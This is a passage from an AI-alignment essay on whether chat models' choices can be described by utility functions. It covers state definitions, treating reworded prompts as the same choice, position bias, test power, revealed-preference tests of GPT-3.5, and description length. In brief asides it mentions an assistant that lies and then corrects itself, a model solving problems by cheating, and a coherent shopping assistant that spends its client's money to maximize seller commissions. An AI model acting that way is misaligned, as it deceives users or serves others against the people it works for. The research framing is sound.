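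Abel and colleagues also found that such failures are common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether any reward would make the policies in each set equally good and better than all others. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set differed more. When acceptable policies only had to beat unacceptable ones and did not have to be equally good, more sets had a suitable reward, but some still had none.

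Even a set with one policy can fail their test, because the test compares policies by the reward each collects from a fixed start. If two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, no reward function can distinguish them. The all-or-nothing utility function likewise could not distinguish two toy models that differ only after a prefilled "coffee".

We can get around the limits in two ways, both of which partly relax the restriction. The first is to allow the reward to consist of several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is then a reward that characterizes it. The second is to put more into the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a two-state counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which the agent must take a different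 action in each state, and notes that constructing a new state resolves it. In the style example, the state for the second question would include the style of the first answer, so the reward could penalize a switch.

For a single chat model, the important question is whether its choices depend on anything the state leaves out. If the state were only the most recent token, the toy model would be in the same state after "Tea or coffee?" and "Coffee or tea?", since both end in a question mark. Under greedy decoding it writes "tea" after the first and "coffee" after the second, so the two words would have to be equally good choices in that state. Nobody models text this way in practice. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the state can't be just "brown" after a model writes that word, because the word doesn't contain enough of the history.

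### When the state is the whole conversation

The usual solution is to include the whole token history in the state. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, defines the state as all the tokens so far, including the system prompt and the user's prompt. Writing a token adds it to the end of the state, and the reward arrives only when the reply is over. Rafailov and colleagues define the state the same way but also allow a reward for each token.

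The version with a single final reward formally matches the setting of the toy theorem because each token determines the next state and only the final state has value. But the final state is the complete token history, so utility can be any function of that history. The all-or-nothing function and the deviation count both qualify, and every greedy policy is optimal for them.

The theorem is still true here, but its condition never holds. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that the theorem is trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and the possible paths form a tree. Only one path then leads to each end state, so we can explain any path as the best way to reach its end state. A greedy model's choices give arrows that link the possible replies to a prompt in a chain without loops, so the arrows never lead from every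 reply to every other.

Another commenter on the post illustrated this with two prize rooms. An agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and from either door it can go to room A or room B. If the state records only the room, an agent that goes to A from the front and to B from the side must value the rooms equally. If the state also records the door, "room A by the front door" and "room B by the side door" can both have a high value, perhaps because the agent likes walking straight ahead, and the rooms no longer have to be equally good.

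Splitting the utility into rewards for each step doesn't by itself constrain it. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes a conversation as an exchange in which the user's messages are observations and the model's messages are actions. It shows that if the reward at each step may depend on the history so far, the expected total reward can represent any preferences between lotteries over complete conversations, provided the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Path-obliviousness, which requires any two paths with the same start and end to be equally good, also adds no constraint here, because only one path connects a text to a longer text that begins with it.

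So the restriction matters only if the state omits some of the history. But a state can also leave out too much. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a precise form of this problem, which is to find the coarsest addition to the physical state that still lets us evaluate history-dependent preferences step by step. For the assistant that always agrees, the state must include the user's opening position, which takes one of three values, but can omit the rest of the transcript.

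### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined preferences over states in response to the exchange between Yudkowsky and Shah. He allowed an agent to value every state it passes through, not just the last, but his objections also apply to preferences over final states alone.

An agent may do anything when its options are equally good, so every policy fits an agent that rates all states equally. We therefore have to rule out some indifference by assumption, and we have to decide how much. Wentworth and Lorell exclude only the case where all final states are equal. If utility depends only on the final position, 21 of the 27 assistants then pass, but 18 of those pass only if two positions tie for the highest utility. One of the 18 ends up for the tram with some users and against it with others, and it passes only because it never ends up undecided. If we forbid all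 ties, only the three assistants that end in the same position with every user pass.

With ten positions instead of three, there are ten billion possible assistants. Forbidding complete indifference excludes about one in 2,800 of them, while forbidding any ties excludes all but one in a billion. How much the claim rules out therefore depends heavily on a rule about ties that the coherence axioms don't supply. Sampling makes this worse, because a model that might endorse any position after any opening can only be represented as indifferent among all of them.

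A commenter on Ngo's argument replied that if we draw the value of each state at random from a continuous range, the probability of any tie is zero. That makes a ban on ties look less arbitrary, but an assistant could still be indifferent about trams, and the ban would rule that out. It may be better to make one option require something the assistant would rather avoid. Suppose the assistant can endorse the user's position only after a tedious search that it otherwise avoids, and it does the search every time. Indifference no longer explains its behavior, because an indifferent assistant would skip the search. As with Yudkowsky's taxi rides, this works only if we know that the assistant would rather avoid the search.

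Ngo also doubts that an agent ever returns to the same state. Someone who travels in a loop comes back slightly older and with new memories. Similarly, if you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, you end up with an ice cream and a memory of refusing one, which is different from having accepted the first time. No coherence axiom stops an agent from caring enormously about that difference, so the two choices can be consistent even though most people would call them inconsistent.

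Chat models are unusual in that a developer can reset one and send it exactly the same text again. But a greedy model will give the same reply, so repeating the text doesn't test anything.

Byrnes replies that in the real world, many different routes lead to what is, as far as anyone can measure, the same endpoint. He grants that physics preserves information, so a preference for never using your little finger could in principle be an extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050, but he considers this an irrelevant technicality. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the agent can observe the entire state, which no real agent could do at the level of molecules.

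Someone still has to decide which differences to ignore. A commenter on Ngo's argument proposed counting two courses of events as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Two robots that twitch in different random patterns then produce the same outcome, so we can no longer rationalize either pattern as the best one. This gives the claim content, but Ngo repeated Shah's objection that the argument then depends on facts about the people who build AI, and only a little on coherence.

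Ngo's remaining objection is that some sensible goals concern a whole course of events. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The world may never, at any single moment, contain enough information to settle whether she succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. "Never deceive the user" is a goal of this kind for a chat model, because an assistant that lies in its second message and corrects itself in the last one could end in the same state as an honest one.

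One response is to write the relevant fact into the final state, for example as a mark that shows whether the assistant ever lied. Byrnes discusses a similar case, in which someone cares about what a ledger of past events will contain on January 1, 2050. If the ledger can be altered, this person could do whatever they liked for years and then change the entries. If nobody can tamper with it, Byrnes thinks we should regard the ledger as a way of building an agent that cares about the path, and stop calling this a preference about the distant future. His *Consequentialism & corrigibility* separates preferences over future states from all others and applies Yudkowsky's argument to the first group. On that view, the argument doesn't cover the honest assistant. Adding a mark for honesty would make the argument apply, but enough marks of this sort would turn the final state into the transcript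 again.

### Four possible end states for a chat model

Suppose utility depends only on the final text, meaning the model's last message. Under greedy decoding, the toy model ends with "tea please" after one prompt and "coffee please" after the other, so those two replies must have equal utility. Both can still rank above a bare "tea" or "coffee", so the toy model coherently prefers to say "please". But if a model answers "Yes" when asked whether 7 is prime and "No" when asked whether 8 is, it must be indifferent between "Yes" and "No", so a preference for correct answers can't be expressed as a preference over final texts.

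If utility depends only on the meaning of the final text, the end state is what the model asserts. "Yes" becomes the statement that 7 is prime, and "No" the statement that 8 is not. The two answers no longer imply conflicting preferences, so the model can prefer true statements to false ones. The assistant that always agrees about the tram must still be indifferent, because its users hold opposite views on the same question. Using this domain requires a rule for when two texts mean the same thing.

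The end state could be the result of a task, such as whether the model gave a correct answer or wrote a program that passes its tests. Utility would then ignore how the model got the result, so it couldn't represent a preference for solving problems without cheating. It also couldn't distinguish inability from indifference. Any model could write the sequence of tokens that makes up a correct proof, so every model can reach it in the theorem's sense. A model that proves some theorems and fails at others would therefore count as indifferent to success, although it may just be bad at mathematics. To avoid this, we would have to count a result as reachable only if the model knows how to bring it about.

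Chen and colleagues give some evidence on how much of a transcript matters for the result. One of their methods for estimating how likely a partial answer is to end in success treats partial answers as the same state if they contain the same numbers. On mathematics problems, its average error was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for a baseline that gives every partial answer to a problem the same estimate. On science questions, where numbers matter less, its error was 0.217 and the baseline's was 0.215, so a way of merging texts can help on one kind of task but not another.

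The end state might be an effect on the world, such as whether the city builds the tram or whether a cup of tea arrives. Many different conversations lead to the same effect, so many conflicts are possible. If a model avoids lying even when a lie wouldn't change the effect, a utility function over effects can't represent that preference. A model also can't observe most of the effects of what it writes, and Wentworth and Lorell warn that their proof fails once the agent is uncertain about the current state.

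Ngo points out that if we may choose an agent's beliefs as well as its utilities, some strange set of beliefs will justify almost anything it does. For example, the assistant that always agrees might want the tram built. It could encourage supporters because it expects them to campaign, and agree with everyone else because it expects people who meet no resistance to lose interest and stay home on the day of the vote. To rule out this explanation, we need separate evidence of what effects the model expects its replies to have.

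## Which differently worded conversations must count as the same choice?

A utility function that depends only on how a conversation ends ignores everything before the end. A milder restriction keeps the whole conversation in view but rules that certain differences between conversations don't matter. We sort token histories into classes and require all histories in a class to have the same utility:

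$$U(h) = U(h') \quad \text{whenever } h \sim h'$$

The notation $h \sim h'$ means that the two histories belong to the same class. If we group histories by their last message alone, we cannot express a preference for correct answers. We can if we also require the question to be the same. This rule groups "Is 7 prime?" with "Is 7 a prime number?" but not with "Is 8 prime?"

With greedy decoding, the toy model answers "Tea or coffee?" with "tea please" and "Coffee or tea?" with "coffee please". Both answers are optimal when utility is defined over token histories, since neither conversation contains a deviation. But if the two prompts are grouped as the same choice, tea is the same outcome whichever drink the user names first. The first answer then requires $u(\text{tea}) \ge u(\text{coffee})$ and the second requires the reverse. Both hold only if the model is indifferent between the drinks,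 and an indifferent model could have named either drink after either prompt.

The grouping rules out more patterns of answers when there are more drinks. Asking about each pair of tea, coffee and water in both orders gives six prompts and 64 possible patterns. Some utility function over histories fits each of the 64. If order makes no difference to the outcome, only eight patterns are consistent, meaning that the model picks the same drink from each pair in both orders.

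### When a difference in wording is a reason

Two prompts should count as the same choice only if the difference between them doesn't affect which answer is better. The order of the options usually doesn't, but it can, since a waiter may name the house specialty first and a search engine puts its best matches at the top. If an experimenter has shuffled the options, their order carries no information, but the model may not be able to tell that from the prompt. If the prompt mentions the shuffle, the model's answer has no good reason to depend on the order.

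Labels such as "A" and "B" give the model even less information, unless they have a meaning of their own, as in "Plan A" and "Plan B", where the second sounds like a fallback. Option A also normally comes first, so if a model favors "A", we can't tell whether the letter or the position is responsible. The experiments in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) make models choose within every possible pair of items. They give the items random identifiers and also control for order and wording.

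One dataset in those experiments consists of moral dilemmas in which the model must name the person to sacrifice. We could instead ask whom to save. If the dilemma involves only two people, A and B, then naming A as the one to sacrifice has the same outcome as naming B as the one to save, so in that sense the questions pose the same choice. But someone who sees a moral difference between picking a victim and picking whom to rescue would object to merging them. So a paraphrase can change what the model is doing when it answers, even if the facts stay the same.

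A model that recommends tea to people who write in English and coffee to people who write in Italian may be using their language as evidence of where they live and what they would enjoy. That wouldn't justify giving them different answers to an arithmetic question. Comparing choices across languages also requires an accurate translation, since "tea" can mean an evening meal in parts of Britain.

Earlier turns work similarly. If a user has mentioned sleeping badly, the model has a reason to suggest tea, which an earlier request for a list of prime numbers wouldn't give it. But if the user asks which drink comes first in the alphabet, the bad sleep is irrelevant too.

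System prompts can change the model's job. An assistant told in its system prompt that the company sells coffee is following instructions when it recommends coffee, and this doesn't conflict with recommending tea elsewhere. Changing "You are a helpful assistant" to "You are an assistant who helps people" adds no new instruction, so it shouldn't change which drink the assistant recommends.

We need to specify which features count when deciding which prompts to merge. If we instead merge any two prompts that differ only slightly, we merge too much. Suppose we merge offers of tea whose prices differ by one cent. Free tea then has the same utility as tea at one cent, which has the same utility as tea at two cents, and after 10,000 steps free tea has the same utility as tea at $100.

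### Testing within one role

A system prompt such as "You are a cautious investor" arguably asks the model to speak for someone else. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes scoring models on how far their answers to invented choice problems depart from the axioms of decision theory. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within the batch. The axioms apply to a single agent's judgments, and he thinks it isn't clear that probability estimates made in different roles should agree.

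Within a role, Andrews treats many differently worded conversations as the same choice. The experimenter first writes a formal problem, such as a set of prices and a budget, and then describes it in several ways. Any axiom violation that results from the different descriptions counts against the model.

When the model assigns probabilities, two descriptions can be enough to produce a violation. If it gives rain a 60 percent chance under one description and a 50 percent chance under another, a bettor can use the first description to sell it a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains, then use the second to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. The bettor keeps 10 cents whether or not it rains.

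Purchases can change with the description without violating the axiom Andrews uses, because the model may be indifferent between them. For example, suppose the model has $10, tea and coffee each cost $1, and it buys ten teas under one description and ten coffees under the other. A violation requires the prices to change too. Suppose tea costs $1.25 and coffee costs $1, and the model buys eight teas when the description mentions tea first. Then we swap the prices and mention coffee first, and it buys eight coffees. Each time, the other purchase would have cost $8 and left $2 for more drinks. If more is better, no utility function over drinks fits both purchases. Andrews measures the violation by how much we must shrink the budgets used to work out what else the model could have afforded before the conflict disappears. Here it disappears just below 80 percent of the original budget, so the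 penalty is 0.2.

Testing within a role can't show what the roles have in common. A model could rank investments one way as a cautious investor and the opposite way as a gambler, and pass both tests. According to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, models can adopt personas with radically different preferences. The study also found a direction in the networks' internal activity that tracks a model's preferences as they shift between prompts and situations. That suggests the roles share some mechanism, but one mechanism can produce many different rankings. So a pass supports a claim only about the model in that role. A developer whose customers all write their own system prompts would probably also want to know whether the model has preferences of its own, which these tests don't establish.

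It can also be unclear what counts as a role. "You are an assistant who loves coffee" could be a new role or just a nudge toward coffee, and Andrews's method allows the answer to change only if it is a new role.

### Who draws the classes?

Broome, the philosopher who invented Maurice and his fear of mountains, thinks that rationality itself draws them. Besides his rule for when two outcomes count as different, he offers a version that keeps the outcomes separate but requires people to be indifferent between them unless there is a good reason to prefer one. He calls this a requirement of indifference. For the toy model, both versions come to

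$$u(\text{tea after A}) = u(\text{tea after B}),$$

and the same for coffee, if the order of two words is no reason to like a drink more. We don't have to ask the model anything, but we do have to judge its reasons. Filipović points out that such judgments depend on the setting, so two people with the same preferences and the same reasoning could be rational in one context and irrational in another. An assistant that favors the first product on a list seems at fault if the list is alphabetical, but not if it runs from best to worst.

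Dreier leaves more of the decision to the chooser. Maurice may count staying home as two different options only if he cares about turning down the mountains. Dreier's remedy is to ask him to compare options that nobody could actually choose between, which can show whether he does care. Similarly, we could ask whether the toy model prefers tea that the user named first to coffee that the user named first, although no single question could name both first.

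The model's answer is more text that may depend on how we phrase the question, so we would first have to decide which phrasings of *that* question count as the same. The model might also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

Filipović also objects that, even for a perfectly honest chooser, the same interests decide which outcomes are distinct and how to rank them, so the distinctions will rarely clash with the ranking. Banning reasons of the form "it was next to Volkswagen" doesn't help much. Herb, the investor with circular tastes in car shares, could say that he expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because of the Second World War, and apply this only when comparing Fiat with Volkswagen. A chat model barred from citing position could likewise claim that the first option sounded more natural.

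Experimenters usually define the classes to suit their purpose. Someone who wants a shopping assistant to handle money sensibly can group prompts by price and budget, as Andrews does. Someone who wants an assistant to adapt its tone would put formal and casual requests in separate classes. The two experimenters can reach different verdicts on the same model without contradicting each other, because they are making different claims. Defining the classes after seeing the answers is risky, because if we split every class in which the model was inconsistent, we end up with utility over histories again.

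In a comment on Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Wei Dai proposed merging things that no optimization process is likely to distinguish. The classes would then depend on facts about the world instead of one experimenter's interests. If nobody who trains, rates or uses the toy model cares whether tea came after prompt A or prompt B, the two conversations would count as the same.

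But some optimization processes are sensitive to very fine details. Companies test which wording of an offer sells more, and sellers compete for first place in a list. The chat model might also count as an optimization process. If its preferences depend on position, the two histories stay in separate classes. So we would need to know the model's preferences before we could draw the classes that were supposed to reveal them.

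For chat models, the experimenter's purpose seems the most workable basis for grouping conversations as the same choice, provided the experimenter states the groups before running the test. This approach doesn't rely on the model's testimony or on a shared view of what counts as a good reason, and a critic who disputes one group can rerun the analysis with those conversations kept separate.

### Strong and weak preferences

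Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes a useful distinction from the AI researcher Daniel Paleka for results that vary with wording. A strong preference survives reasonable changes of context, wording and framing, while a weak preference appears in the average over many trials but flips when the conditions change. This leaves open who decides which changes are reasonable, and therefore which conversations count as the same choice.

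Strength in this sense has little to do with the size of a preference. When the toy model samples its tokens, it picks tea 80 percent of the time after prompt A and 30 percent after prompt B. If both prompts are equally common, it picks tea 55 percent of the time overall. A second model that picks tea 55 percent of the time after each prompt has the same average, but only its slight preference is strong, because it is the same after both prompts.

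The average in the first case also depends on the mix of prompts. If 70 percent of users ask "Tea or coffee?", the toy model picks tea 65 percent of the time. If only 30 percent do, it picks tea 45 percent of the time and seems to prefer coffee. The second model picks tea 55 percent of the time with any mix.

Nottingham spent a year trying to extract utility functions from language models and came away more doubtful that these functions describe the models well, partly because the models' choices depend so much on context and are random even when the context is fixed. The randomness alone isn't a serious problem, since a random-utility model allows for it, but the dependence on context is more serious. Nottingham would rather describe a model by its probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which is accurate but equivalent to the next-token policy.

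### What averaging over order can hide

Experimenters often deal with position bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. Here is what this does to five models:

| Model | Chance of tea when tea comes first | Chance of tea when tea comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, greedy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Toy model, sampling | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
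| Slight but steady preference for tea | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Strong pull toward the first option | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The greedy toy model always picks the drink that comes first, but averaged over both orders, its choices look the same as those of a model that picks at random. If we keep only the average, we can't distinguish a model that is indifferent between the drinks from one that ignores them.

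Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models express indifference between two options by picking the same position in both orders. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in either order when the sum was $10,000, and the car in either order when the sum was $1,000. A model with a fixed bias toward the letter A would have answered "A" every time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging over both orders made their fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

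The example rules out pure position bias, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000. Let $d$ be the utility of the money minus the utility of the car, and let $b$ be a fixed bonus for whichever option comes first. A greedy model takes the money when $d + b > 0$ if the money comes first, and when $d - b > 0$ if it comes second. It picks the first option in both orders when $d$ is between $-b$ and $b$. That can be true of a model that mildly prefers the car as well as an indifferent one, and averaging over the two orders scores both at 50 percent. Better prediction doesn't establish indifference either, because removing a large position effect would improve prediction whether or not the effect was the model's way of expressing indifference.

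Varying the sum in smaller steps would narrow down where the model is indifferent between the car and the money. Suppose a model switches from the car to the money at $2,000 when the money comes first and at $5,000 when it comes second. Then $d = -b$ at $2,000 and $d = b$ at $5,000, so the model is indifferent at some sum between the two.

For sampled answers, the bonus can be part of the statistical model. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that act as judges, fits a score for each item and a separate order effect for each judge. With the toy model, $d$ is now the score of tea minus the score of coffee, and the log-odds of tea are $d + b$ when tea comes first and $d - b$ when it comes second:

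$$d + b = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad d - b = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = -0.85.$$

This gives $d = 0.27$ and $b = 1.12$. Without the order effect, the toy model would pick tea 57 percent of the time, close to the plain average of 55. For the model in the last row of the table, the plain average is 52 percent but the corrected figure is 70. With one pair in two orders, the two methods always agree on which drink is ahead, but averaging can make a clear preference look like a near tie. The correction assumes the order effect is the same size for every pair, which would be false for a judge that is influenced by position only when the items are hard to compare.

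An order effect can also look like a circular preference. Suppose we ask "Tea or coffee?", "Coffee or water?" and "Water or tea?", and a model picks the first drink 80 percent of the time in each case. It seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If we fit a fixed score for each drink plus an order effect, all three drinks get the same score and the order effect explains the whole circle. But this explanation depends on our assumption that the scores are fixed, and a model with circular preferences could give the same answers. To distinguish the two, we have to reverse the questions. If we ask "Coffee or tea?", a model with the position bias will usually switch to coffee, while a model with the circular preference will usually still pick tea.

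## When does a good fit between a utility function and a model's choices mean something?

Suppose a model picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, regardless of which drink the question names first. These choices fit a ranking of the drinks. But the choices of a model that tossed a coin for each pair would also fit a ranking three times out of four, so the fit is weak evidence. The power of a test is the probability that someone choosing at random would fail it, and here it is 25 percent. If the preference domain is token histories, the power is zero no matter how many questions we ask.

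### Counting the ways to fail

With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If a coin decides each one, every pattern of answers is equally likely, so we only need to count the patterns without a cycle. Any such pattern has one item that beats all the others. Otherwise we could step from each item to one that beats it, and we would eventually come back to an item we had already visited, which makes a cycle. If we remove the top item, the same argument gives a second item, then a third, and so on. A pattern without a cycle is therefore a ranking, and there are $n!$ rankings:

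$$P(\text{no cycle}) = \frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}$$

| Items | Pairs | Chance that random answers form a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |

A test's power depends on which questions we ask as well as how many. A good sorting procedure finds the order of ten items in at most 22 questions, because it never asks one whose answer already follows from earlier answers. None of those answers can create a cycle, so a test that asked only those questions would have no power. All the power comes from the remaining 23 or more questions.

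When a model compares many items, a single slip is enough to fail the strict test. Counting circular groups shows how far its answers are from a ranking. Ten items form 120 groups of three, and choosing by coin toss makes 30 of them circular on average. A model with two circular groups fails the strict test too, but its answers are much closer to a ranking than to coin tosses.

High power against a coin tosser doesn't guarantee power against other ways of answering. If an experimenter always names the drinks in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first one will produce a perfect ranking of any number of drinks. Asking each question in both orders exposes this model, but not one that always picks the drink with the longer name, because that model does rank the drinks, though only by the length of their names.

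### When the answers are probabilities

When a model samples its answers, each pair of items has a choice probability instead of a single answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the random-utility model with Gumbel noise, applied to pairs, gives each item a utility and sets the odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ to $e^{u_i - u_j}$. Only differences in utility affect the odds, so $n$ items have $n-1$ free utilities to fit $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities. Three items have two free utilities for three probabilities, and ten items have nine for 45, so an exact fit for ten items requires the probabilities to satisfy 36 independent constraints.

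The restriction is that odds multiply along a chain:

$$\frac{P(i \succ k)}{P(k \succ i)} = \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} \times \frac{P(j \succ k)}{P(k \succ j)}$$

Suppose a model picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water 80 percent of the time each, although the chain from tea to coffee to water requires 94 percent for tea over water. Detecting this discrepancy takes many answers per pair. With 20, it is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, while with 200 it is about 4.5.

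A model that answers by coin toss passes this test, because odds of one to one multiply correctly along any chain. The Bradley–Terry model fits its answers exactly by giving every option the same utility. A good fit is therefore evidence of preferences only if the fitted utilities differ and predict the answers better than equal utilities do. If a model almost always picks the same option from each pair, the multiplication rule is hard to check, because distinguishing odds of a thousand to one from odds of a million to one takes a huge number of answers. The test then mostly amounts to looking for cycles.

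The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much a model of choice can fit. If utilities have normally distributed noise and each item has its own noise level, three items give four free parameters for three pairwise probabilities. Yet this model can't make tea beat coffee, coffee beat water and water beat tea more than half the time each, because the item with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

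### Choices from budgets

Economists can learn more from a purchase than from a choice between two items, because a shopper who buys one bundle of goods turns down every other bundle they could afford. But *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that utility maximization alone still rules out nothing, since a constant utility function fits any set of purchases. Economists therefore also assume that more is better.

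Under that assumption, if a shopper buys bundle $x$ when bundle $y$ costs no more, $x$ is at least as good as $y$. If $y$ costs strictly less, $x$ is strictly better, because the shopper could have bought $y$ and a little more of everything. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of these comparisons that includes a strict one.

Here is a violation by a shopper with $20 to spend each time:

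| Trip | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of water | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | 10 teas |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | 10 coffees |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | 10 waters |

On the first trip, ten coffees would have cost only $10, so ten teas are strictly better than ten coffees. By the same reasoning, ten coffees are better than ten waters, and ten waters are better than ten teas. No two trips conflict by themselves. For instance, ten teas would have cost $30 on the second trip, so buying coffee then doesn't contradict buying tea on the first.

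In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is the only restriction. If a finite set of purchases satisfies it, some continuous utility function that rises with every good fits them all. The hard part of the proof shows that GARP guarantees a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase $t$, such that for every pair of purchases

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

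Here $x_t$ is the bundle, $p_t$ is the list of prices, and the dot means adding up price times quantity. We can think of $u_t$ as the utility of the bundle and $\lambda_t$ as the value of an extra dollar. The utility function is then

$$U(x) = \min_t \big[\,u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)\,\big].$$

The inequalities ensure that $U(x_t) = u_t$. If another bundle $x$ cost no more than $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, then $p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$ is zero or negative, so $U(x)$ is at most $u_t$. Every purchase therefore maximized $U$ among the bundles the shopper could afford.

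*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, notes that rich data on individuals almost always contain at least some GARP violations. Economists therefore report Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index, the largest fraction to which every budget can be scaled so that all the violations disappear. An index of 1 normally means perfect consistency. The shopper in the table scores 0.5, because each rejected bundle cost half as much as the purchase. Economists can use the same method to assess stricter claims, such as expected-utility maximization, by finding how far budgets must shrink before the choices fit.

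Power depends on the budgets. Suppose a shopper spends $30 on each of two trips. Tea costs $1 and coffee costs $2 on the first trip, and the prices swap on the second. The two purchases conflict only if the shopper buys fewer than ten teas when tea is cheap and fewer than ten coffees when coffee is cheap. Someone who picks a random point on each budget line has a one in three chance of doing each, so the power is one in nine. If only the income changes between trips, no purchases can conflict. The economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 to measure power this way, by simulating shoppers who choose at random and counting how many violate GARP.

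### GPT-3.5 as a shopper

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave an early version of this test to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In each run, the model made 25 choices, each dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. The four settings used different pairs of goods: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for the model or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. In each setting, 81 to 95 of 100 runs had no GARP violations, and the average index was at least 0.997. A sample of Americans given the same tasks averaged 0.963 to 0.985, depending on the setting. In a Bronars simulation, 99.9 percent of random choosers violated GARP.

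GPT-3.5's consistency depended on the format. The original prompts gave prices as the number of units one point would buy. When the prompts instead gave the number of points one unit would cost, the averages fell to between 0.70 and 0.90, even though the budgets were identical. The averages also fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 when the model chose from a menu of 11 options on each budget line. A short menu can produce GARP violations even for a chooser with a well-behaved utility function, so the test itself may explain some of this second drop. People also became less consistent with menus, but their drop was smaller than GPT-3.5's.

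Andrews cautions that these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. The 25 budgets gave ample power to detect random choice, but with two goods, purchases can't form a cycle of three or more unless some pair already conflicts. The tests therefore could not have revealed the important kind of failure shown in the three-drink table. Experimenters can easily ask a chat model about many goods and thousands of budgets, which would make the test much more demanding.

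The fitted preferences are another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters, a weight on one of the goods and a curvature. Across all four settings, GPT-3.5's weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 and its curvature between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, the curvature ranged from 0.33 for sharing money to 0.98 for waiting for it.

If both parameters are 0.5, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. For example, if a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, 75 points go to meat and 25 to tomatoes. A model that applied this rule to any two numbers would satisfy GARP in every setting, even if it had no particular attitude to risk, waiting, strangers or food. Chen and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism, so their results don't establish that GPT-3.5 used this rule. But the Bronars simulation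 can't rule it out, since it only compares the model with random choosers.

### Coherent about what?

Andrews proposes a scoring method that penalizes inconsistent purchases by 1 minus the efficiency index. Developers could also use this penalty in training, and computing it requires no human judgment of which answers are good. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them, so no other test of the same purchases can show otherwise.

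The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this with probability one, provided the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that problem's prices and income.

He warns, more importantly, that coherence doesn't restrict which objective a model maximizes. A model that satisfies all the axioms behaves as if it had definite beliefs and a definite utility function, but "both could be terrible." For example, an assistant might spend its client's money on whatever earns the seller the largest commission. If every product pays some commission, the assistant's utility rises with every good, and its purchases pass GARP at any prices. The client would need to know what the utility function rewards, and can't learn that from a high index.

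### Requiring a short utility function

Limiting the length of the utility function's description also makes a good fit informative, even if the domain is token histories. Suppose a greedy model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, so there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns of answers. There are fewer than $2^{51}$ descriptions of 50 bits or less. If we allow only utility functions with such descriptions, and forbid ties, they can fit at most one pattern in about 560 trillion. The deviation count for an arbitrary pattern would need a description longer than 50 bits.

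Some trivial policies still pass, such as a program that always writes "tea", because its utility function takes one line to state. We can exclude this program by requiring the utility function to be much shorter than the policy, because its policy also takes one line. Perfect chess play would meet this requirement, because the rules and the goal of winning fit on a few pages, while a table of the best move in every position would be astronomically long.

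But adding an instruction to search every possible game turns those few pages into a short program for perfect chess. The program would take far too long to run, but it still describes the policy. So the shortest description of an optimal policy is never much longer than its utility function plus a general search procedure. The comparison makes sense only if we measure the policy in a form that runs in reasonable time, such as the weights of a trained network. A page of text that predicted a chat model's choices without running the network would then be an impressive compression.

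The search procedure assumes a perfect maximizer, but real choosers make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether favoring simpler explanations can separate a chooser's goals from its errors, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an explanation of behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward.

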